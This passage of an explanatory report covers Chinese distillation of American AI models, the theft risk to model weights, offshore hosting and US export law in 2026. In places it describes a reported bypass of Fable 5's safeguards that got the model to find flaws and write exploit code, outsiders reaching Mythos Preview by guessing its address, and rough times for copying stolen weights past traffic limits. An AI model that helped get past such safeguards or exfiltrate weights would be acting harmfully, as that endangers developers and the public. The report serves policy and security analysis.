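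Some exchanges came from customers' requests rather than from prompts that researchers wrote for training. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers.

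This practice exposed those customers' data to Anthropic, an American company. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu for Kimi to analyse. Anthropic also received working passwords for a Russian government database through DeepSeek. A company that copies a model through hosted access can therefore leak its customers' secrets to the model's owner, which would not happen if it held the weights.

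### The replies and the public evidence

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the September advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. After the Kimi K3 accusation in July, the Foreign Ministry had attributed China's progress to "self-reliance", according to *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026). The companies have said much less. *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* (The Straits Times) reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory.

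The ministry is right that distillation is common. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Lambert's team used large amounts of synthetic data for Olmo 3. American companies also build on Chinese work. The maker of the coding tool Cursor acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model, Newsday reported, though Moonshot had published that model for others to use. Anthropic's complaint is about false identities and broken terms of service, and the ministry does not answer it by arguing that the technique is neutral.

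In July, Beijing similarly accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Most of the evidence against the Chinese companies is in records that the American companies hold. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It said some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Such specific claims are less likely to be invented, but outsiders cannot check them.

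The evidence for government involvement is weaker. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld points out that this was an inference made without direct evidence that the state directed anything.

The claim about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 is the most doubtful of the main accusations. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of public evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot also had little time to use Fable 5, which was unavailable for part of June because of the Commerce Department's letter, before announcing K3 in mid-July. Lambert concluded that Fable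 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. The agencies nevertheless repeated the claim in September. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers late in training, but it had far more time to use answers from older models.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a similar problem. They wrote that its campaign helped train R1 and V3, but the American models they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions.

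### The amount of data and its price

If each of the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens. Moonshot pretrained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Miraflow, so the exchanges would equal about 0.4 per cent of that amount.

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. Olmo 3's had 20 billion tokens, so 58 billion would be nearly three times as many. Alibaba could not have built a base model from this data, but it had more than enough for fine-tuning.

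The assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange may be low for coding agents, which read long files. For the February campaigns, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, the 28.8 million exchanges would contain roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens, or 2 to 5 per cent of Kimi K2's pretraining data. The useful amount would be smaller, because an agent often resends the same text at each step of a task and the company would discard many answers.

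The data would also be cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens that a customer sends to Kimi K3 and $15 per million that the model writes, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. K3 costs slightly less than the leading Western models, so its prices are a rough low estimate of theirs. Even if the model wrote all 58 billion tokens, the bill at K3's rates would be about $860,000. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, it would be at most $11 million, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions.

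Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude at 70 to 90 per cent below official prices, according to Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The resellers fund part of the discount by selling records of customers' conversations to Chinese model makers. The discount would cut the $860,000 bill to between about $90,000 and $260,000. Higher prices alone are therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded company.

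### Whether Chinese progress depends on it

According to CNN, the agencies concluded from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models.

The scale shows that the companies found the data worth collecting, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American data, which only the Chinese companies could do. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one company. In April, Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not shown how much Chinese innovation relied on distillation.

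Lambert has made the most detailed independent estimate. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter, but thought the larger Moonshot and MiniMax collections could meaningfully improve post-training. He did not consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' abilities. He made that estimate in February, before Anthropic reported over 80 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. But in his later article, written after the release of Kimi K3, he still thought distillation was becoming less important as companies did more reinforcement learning.

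The Chinese companies' published methods are evidence of independent work. Moonshot described two changes to K3's internal design. One reduces the memory and computation needed for long inputs, and the other lets each layer of the network choose which earlier layers to draw on. Moonshot said that these and other improvements made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor. Moonshot could not have copied this design from Claude's answers, because they do not reveal how Claude is built. But Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data, so its published work does not rule out distillation.

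K3's test results are also ambiguous. The model scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in a British test of hacking, and it was weak at mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests such gaps could be a sign of distillation. They could equally mean Moonshot focused on the benchmarks customers look at.

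Zhipu's progress in hacking is harder to explain by copying alone. Its GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, yet Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public and saw no attempt to distil it. Zhipu therefore probably reached that level without Mythos Preview's answers, although it collected hacking answers from another American company's leading model.

A distilled model can also outperform the model it learned from. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of this to good distillation from Opus within the company. Just Security cites research arguing that once a few Chinese companies have extracted an ability, others can pick it up from those companies' open-weight models without distilling an American model themselves. Counts for each company may therefore understate the effect on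 China as a whole.

On current evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese companies time in post-training, especially in fields that are new to them. They still have to design and train the base model, and do most of the reinforcement learning, with their own engineers and chips.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Model makers can check customers' identities, watch for unusual patterns of use and close the accounts they suspect. Anthropic also bans Chinese-owned customers. But a single request used for distillation looks like any other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that finding unauthorised distillation would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". The pattern becomes clear only across thousands of requests, and a large honest customer or a team of researchers testing the model may produce a similar one.

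A maker can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives summaries of its reasoning, which help a student model less than the full reasoning would. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the joint advisory recommends secretly giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning or a weaker model. Makers could also add controlled noise to the model's answers, but this can make them less accurate.

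These measures also burden honest users. Summarised reasoning makes it harder for them to see where an answer went wrong, and identity checks take time and require personal information. Secret downgrades are the most troubling because a wrongly suspected business could pay full price for worse answers without knowing it had reason to appeal. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but the maker first has to recognise who they are. Asking suspected customers for proof of identity before weakening their service would be fairer, though it would also warn the real distillers.

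Sharing information between AI developers burdens users less. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now exchange details of suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. A single developer may see only a small part of a campaign that spreads its requests across several companies' models.

The exchange is still limited because the companies are competitors and are unsure what antitrust law allows them to tell each other. Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the rules in its June letter, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information, and Congress passed a law to the same effect the next year. Just Security's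 article proposes a similar agency statement and law for distillation.

None of these defences is likely to stop distillation completely. Uren points out that university staff, programmers and hobbyists in China also pay for unauthorised access to American models, so resellers would still have customers if AI companies stopped buying. He expects resellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Fable 5 probably prevented Chinese companies from distilling it, but only by cutting off everyone else as well.

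## Could the model simply be stolen?

Refusing to sell a model to a hostile company protects little if that company's government can steal the weights. Agreeing to share a model also adds to the risk of theft, because each authorised copy can be stolen too. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The leading companies can probably keep out most criminals, but a major state that made the theft a priority might well succeed.

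### How a thief could copy the weights

A maker usually trains a model on a few clusters that it controls closely, but it needs many more machines to serve customers. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that these include rented chips and shared data centres in many places, and that the model file on them stays the same over millions of requests. A thief needs only one copy, so a poorly protected one is a risk even if the maker guards the rest well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, lists targeting such copies among 38 methods of attack.

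Authorised recipients have already leaked models, without anyone needing to break into the developer's own systems. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online after Meta gave them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

A thief working over a network has to move a very large file. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second link. Over a 100-gigabit link, which is common in data centres, the transfer would take less than four minutes. Compression shortens these times, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression methods designed for theft can shorten them considerably.

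Limits on outgoing traffic can make theft much slower. Suppose one copy of the model serves 50 agents, each of which writes 100 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Their combined output is 160,000 bits a second. If the machines holding that copy could send no more than this, stealing the uncompressed weights would take over four years. But a data centre with 1,000 copies would need 1,000 times that allowance, and a thief who could use all of it would finish in about 39 hours. The limit therefore works best when it applies to each small group of machines rather than to the whole data centre.

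Some experts RAND consulted called such limits an extremely useful defence that would barely affect honest use, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm ordinary work. Companies sometimes have good reasons to move the weights, for instance to a new data centre, and a thief could exploit any exception made for such transfers. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

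### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and used their advice to define five security levels. Many people in the field still use these levels to describe how well a company protects its weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, prompt software updates |
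| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers of defence |

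Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The step from SL3 to SL4 is large because the attackers change from criminals to states, which may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. At SL4, RAND advises building the critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software alone. This may mean redesigning the data centre.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared, but building data centres that meet it is much harder than writing it.

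The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates that nobody has publicly tested against the attackers they describe.

### Where the leading companies stand

A mid-2026 assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic has adopted some measures from SL4, including a rule that only approved programs may run and limits on outgoing traffic. It enforces those limits through its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but it has published less about them.

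These placements rely heavily on what the companies disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers promise to protect their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* described the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller than before but weakly enforced. Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

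Anthropic first applied ASL-3, a standard on its own scale, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That same month, it removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covers, according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's similarly named SL3 covers insiders, so a company could have met ASL-3 and still fallen short of SL3.

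Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's security must now protect against insiders. The new policy also recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders including the chief executive, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

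In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. It reserved SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement.

### Weights, trade secrets and access

Reports of "stolen AI" can refer to different losses. A thief who takes the weights can run the model, one who takes trade secrets learns how to build or run models, and one who gets unauthorised access can use the model until the maker notices.

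According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of closed weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025. The best-known breaches at AI companies in 2026 involved access or source code instead. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have a strong reason to keep the theft secret, since the developer might fix the vulnerability if it found out.

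The best-documented theft of AI trade secrets is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors into one supercomputer. The files did not include a model's weights.

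Soon after the uploads began, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. Ding later founded another company in China, Zhisuan, and did not tell Google about the offer or the company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google so that Ding would appear to be in the office. The Cipher Brief reports that Google detected the unauthorised uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first one.

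In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months.

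The case is good evidence that one employee with ordinary access can take valuable material for a year without being caught. It is much weaker evidence of a Chinese state operation, although American officials presented it as economic espionage. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professional intelligence service would presumably carry out a theft more competently.

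Trade secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are not all in one file. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on a useful research idea. Limits on outgoing network traffic would not prevent that. The recipient would still need engineers and computing power to use the idea, but could apply it to several generations of models.

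Theft of access is the easiest kind of theft to reverse. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group, which communicated in a private Discord chat, showed journalists screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. According to Fortune (2026), one member's job at an outside contractor also helped the group get in.

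Anthropic said the reported access came through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence its own systems were affected. The outsiders could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. The incident is still a bad sign for restricted sharing, because the outsiders got around Anthropic's limits on the model within a day through a supplier's weak controls.

Other lapses exposed information about the companies' products. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published information about Mythos Preview and, separately, the source code of Claude Code. Claude Code is a program that sends requests to Claude, so its source code does not let anyone run the model without Anthropic.

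### What the risk of theft means for sharing

Some security specialists want AI companies to secure their models before sharing them more widely. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with the models that companies use internally. Some of these have no safeguards because researchers need to test what the model can do without them, and others have extra training in dangerous subjects. A thief could therefore get a more dangerous model than any customer can buy. The article proposes a minimum of roughly SL4 for the riskiest internal models.

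Companies cannot do all of this alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' classified information about threats, and that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most. The highest-ranked item was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, though the company does not sell the kind of government deterrence that ranked highest.

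One could also argue from the same weaknesses that refusing to sell is pointless. If China can steal whatever it wants, an American company that turns away Chinese customers loses revenue without protecting anything. Supporters of this view can point to the Soviet spies who obtained American atomic secrets in the 1940s despite strict wartime secrecy. They can also cite Christopher Wray, then FBI director, who told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1.

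The argument that a rival could simply steal the model assumes that theft is as easy and as useful as a purchase. RAND's highest category of attack covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritise, and even those states cannot prioritise every model. A successful theft yields one version of the model, and the state might not share it with companies for fear of revealing how it got in. The thief also needs the hardware to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, more than the 20 or so needed just to hold its weights.

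Hosted access gives a Chinese customer new versions and the use of American chips, which theft would not easily replace, so refusing access still denies the customer something. If theft were likely, spending more on security would be a more direct response than selling the weights, which would make the loss certain.

Strict security also has drawbacks, especially for research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who are not allowed to discuss their work with colleagues will repeat each other's mistakes. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

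A company that accepts these burdens alone puts itself at a disadvantage. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an article by an outside critic of the companies, argues that full protection would require SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt it alone while racing less careful competitors. The article considered SL3 appropriate for the models of the time, mainly because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. That judgement is harder to defend for the stronger models of 2026, which would be more useful to a state.

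Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims, including those about security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise modelled on financial audits. Independent experts would examine confidential material, sometimes on the company's premises and under strict non-disclosure agreements. They would publish their conclusions but share the sensitive details only with the company's board or, in some cases, regulators.

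The proposal has four levels of assurance, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Each auditor might leak information or face pressure from a foreign government, but a few vetted auditors add little risk when far more employees already have access. A company that refuses all outside scrutiny on security grounds is asking governments to trust precautions that no outsider has examined.

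### Weights hosted abroad

Model weights are harder to secure in a foreign data centre because the host country has physical control of the building. A developer or its cloud partner may use one anyway because it wants computers near foreign customers, or because it needs electricity and money that another country can offer.

The standard example is Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). G42 had worked with Chinese companies, including Huawei, which worried American officials. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

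Microsoft said it and G42 were bound to security standards by an agreement drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters the partnership could eventually involve sending weights to the UAE. He said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter physical access. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties and take the dispute to arbitration in London.

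The partnership soon became part of a much larger build-up in the Gulf:

- In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it.
- In November 2025 Microsoft said that it was using Nvidia chips in the UAE to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and its own researchers.
- In the same month the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The department made the sales conditional on security and reporting requirements.

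Some of the promises are fairly easy to check. Inspectors can count chips, look for Huawei equipment and examine who owns a company. G42 has also published a safety framework, one of the 12 listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But checking that nobody has copied the weights is much harder, because copying leaves the original file in place. An inspector could find every chip in place and every lock intact months after a theft. Logs might reveal the transfer, unless the thief had altered them.

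Contracts offer little protection against this kind of loss. A penalty would punish G42 if Microsoft discovered a breach, but it would not recover the weights, and it would do even less if the Emirati state took them itself. RAND includes armed break-ins and military takeovers in its list of attacks, and warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against companies on their own soil. A seizure is unlikely because the UAE is an American partner with strong reasons to protect its access to American chips, but this depends on relations staying good for as long as the weights are valuable.

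A new data centre with strict controls in Abu Dhabi might resist thieves better than an older shared site in the United States. The special risk of a foreign site is that the authorities a company would normally call for help might be the ones taking the weights.

### Protecting weights with hardware

Hardware could let a maker use machines that it does not fully trust. Companies already encrypt weights in storage and while sending them, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. A person who controls the machine can then try to copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. In a typical design it works as follows:

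1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip records which software is running and signs the record with its key.
3. The maker's own server, which can be in another country, checks the signature. It sends the key to the weights only if the chip is genuine and the software is an approved version.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area. The machine's owner sees only encrypted data.

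This would give the maker back some of the control it loses by placing weights on a partner's machines. If relations with the host broke down, the maker could refuse to send the key the next time a machine started, leaving the host with an encrypted file it could not use. A maker in California could also verify which software was running in Abu Dhabi without relying on the host's word.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Two years later, the experts in Gekker and colleagues' study still ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security, which suggests that much of the work remains unfinished.

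The protected areas on processors are hardest to defend against a host with physical control of the machines. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one. The attack requires someone to open the server, which is much easier for the host than for a remote hacker.

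A more ambitious proposal, which Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked eighth, is a tamper-proof module for the weights. Banks already keep encryption keys in sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. A module for AI would similarly answer requests without releasing the weights. It would be much harder to build, because it would have to hold terabytes of data and contain or protect the powerful chips that run the model.

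Neither technology would stop a host from misusing a model it is allowed to query, since the answers leave the protected area by design. The maker would still need its ordinary safeguards and account checks.

Until the hardware is ready, a developer can keep its newest weights in its home country and serve Gulf customers over the network. The distance adds a fraction of a second to each request, which matters little for most work. The Gulf data centres could run older models or open-weight ones, whose weights are already public and so not worth stealing.

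## What does export law say about AI models?

American export law covers the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre much more clearly than the model running on them. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. It wrote a rule for model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, and in June 2026 it treated the use of two Anthropic models as an export for 18 days. By December 2026 no American export rule dealt specifically with model weights, and most hosted access needed no licence. The department could still require a licence for any one company by sending it a letter.

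### What makes an item controlled

The department's powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and "technology". Technology here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Whether a company needs a licence depends on four things:

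1. The item. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. Anything else the regulations cover goes into a residual class called EAR99, which companies can send to most places freely.
2. The destination. A listed item may need a licence for China but not for Japan.
3. The recipient. Sending something to a company on the Entity List often requires a licence even if the item is in the residual class.
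4. The use. Some uses, such as work for the military intelligence services of certain countries, trigger a licence requirement for any item the regulations cover.

BIS can also impose a requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letters are private, and a broader public restriction often follows.

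When a foreigner in the United States receives controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program), export law treats the transfer as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to recipients who are US permanent residents, or to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

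### Why open-weight models are exempt

The regulations do not apply to most published technology and software, meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. Posting a model's weights on an open download site normally meets this test. A company might therefore need a licence to send a file privately to a Chinese laboratory, but not to publish the same file for anyone to download. Encryption software is a partial exception that dates from disputes in the 1990s.

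Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the exclusion protects free access to information. The exclusion is sensible for research papers, because requiring licenses for them would amount to censorship. It is harder to defend for the weights of a model that can write working exploits, since publishing them gives every adversary a copy at once. But ending the exclusion would do little about the open-weight models that already exist, and the most capable of those come from Chinese developers, who don't need American permission to publish.

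The same article suggests that in June 2026 Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion because it covers widely distributed software. This argument looks weak because, although many people had used Anthropic's model, none had received a copy they could pass on.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with most duties to begin on 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule added a category to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 chips would reach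 the threshold in about a month. Open-weight models were exempt at any size.

For both chips and weights, the rule divided the world into three tiers:

- Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies could receive them with few restrictions.
- Most other countries faced limits on the number of chips they could buy, and their companies would have needed a licence to receive closed weights.
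- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.

The rule targeted transfers that a model's maker cannot undo and left ordinary use of hosted models alone. Its threshold of 10^26 training operations was less well chosen, because training computation is only a rough measure of danger. A small model distilled from a large one could have strong hacking skills while staying well below that threshold.

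On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties began, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. Allied governments and the industry had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS deleted most of it, including 4E091.

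### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released to a small group of vetted partners doing defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government and expressly did not create mandatory licensing of models.

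At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have either model. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

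The letter gave two legal grounds:

- The 2018 act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

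Both grounds have problems. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the review and public notice procedure that the act requires for emerging technologies. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown lawyers writing in Mondaq accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

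A practical argument for the worldwide scope is that an order covering only users who admitted to being in China would have been easy to evade. Anthropic's reports describe Chinese companies reaching Claude through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. But the same argument would justify banning Americans, because people opening fraudulent accounts can claim to be American too.

### What prompted the order

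Both sides say the order resulted from a report of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

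Anthropic described a much milder problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had also got the model to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail missing from the first statement. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese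 company. Outsiders could check this more easily than most company claims because the other models are available, but they would need the details of Amazon's report.

Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House had also issued the order partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Lutnick's letter did mention diversion to Chinese military intelligence, but this adds little support to the account, since section 744.22 requires the department to find such a risk. The outcome of the dispute also suggests that Amazon's report mattered more. Anthropic's main technical concession was a filter against the method in that report, and such a filter would not keep out a group that had a working account.

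Some observers suspected that the June order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. Sacks denied any connection. Officials' concern did extend beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. Unlike that request, the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

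### How the order ended

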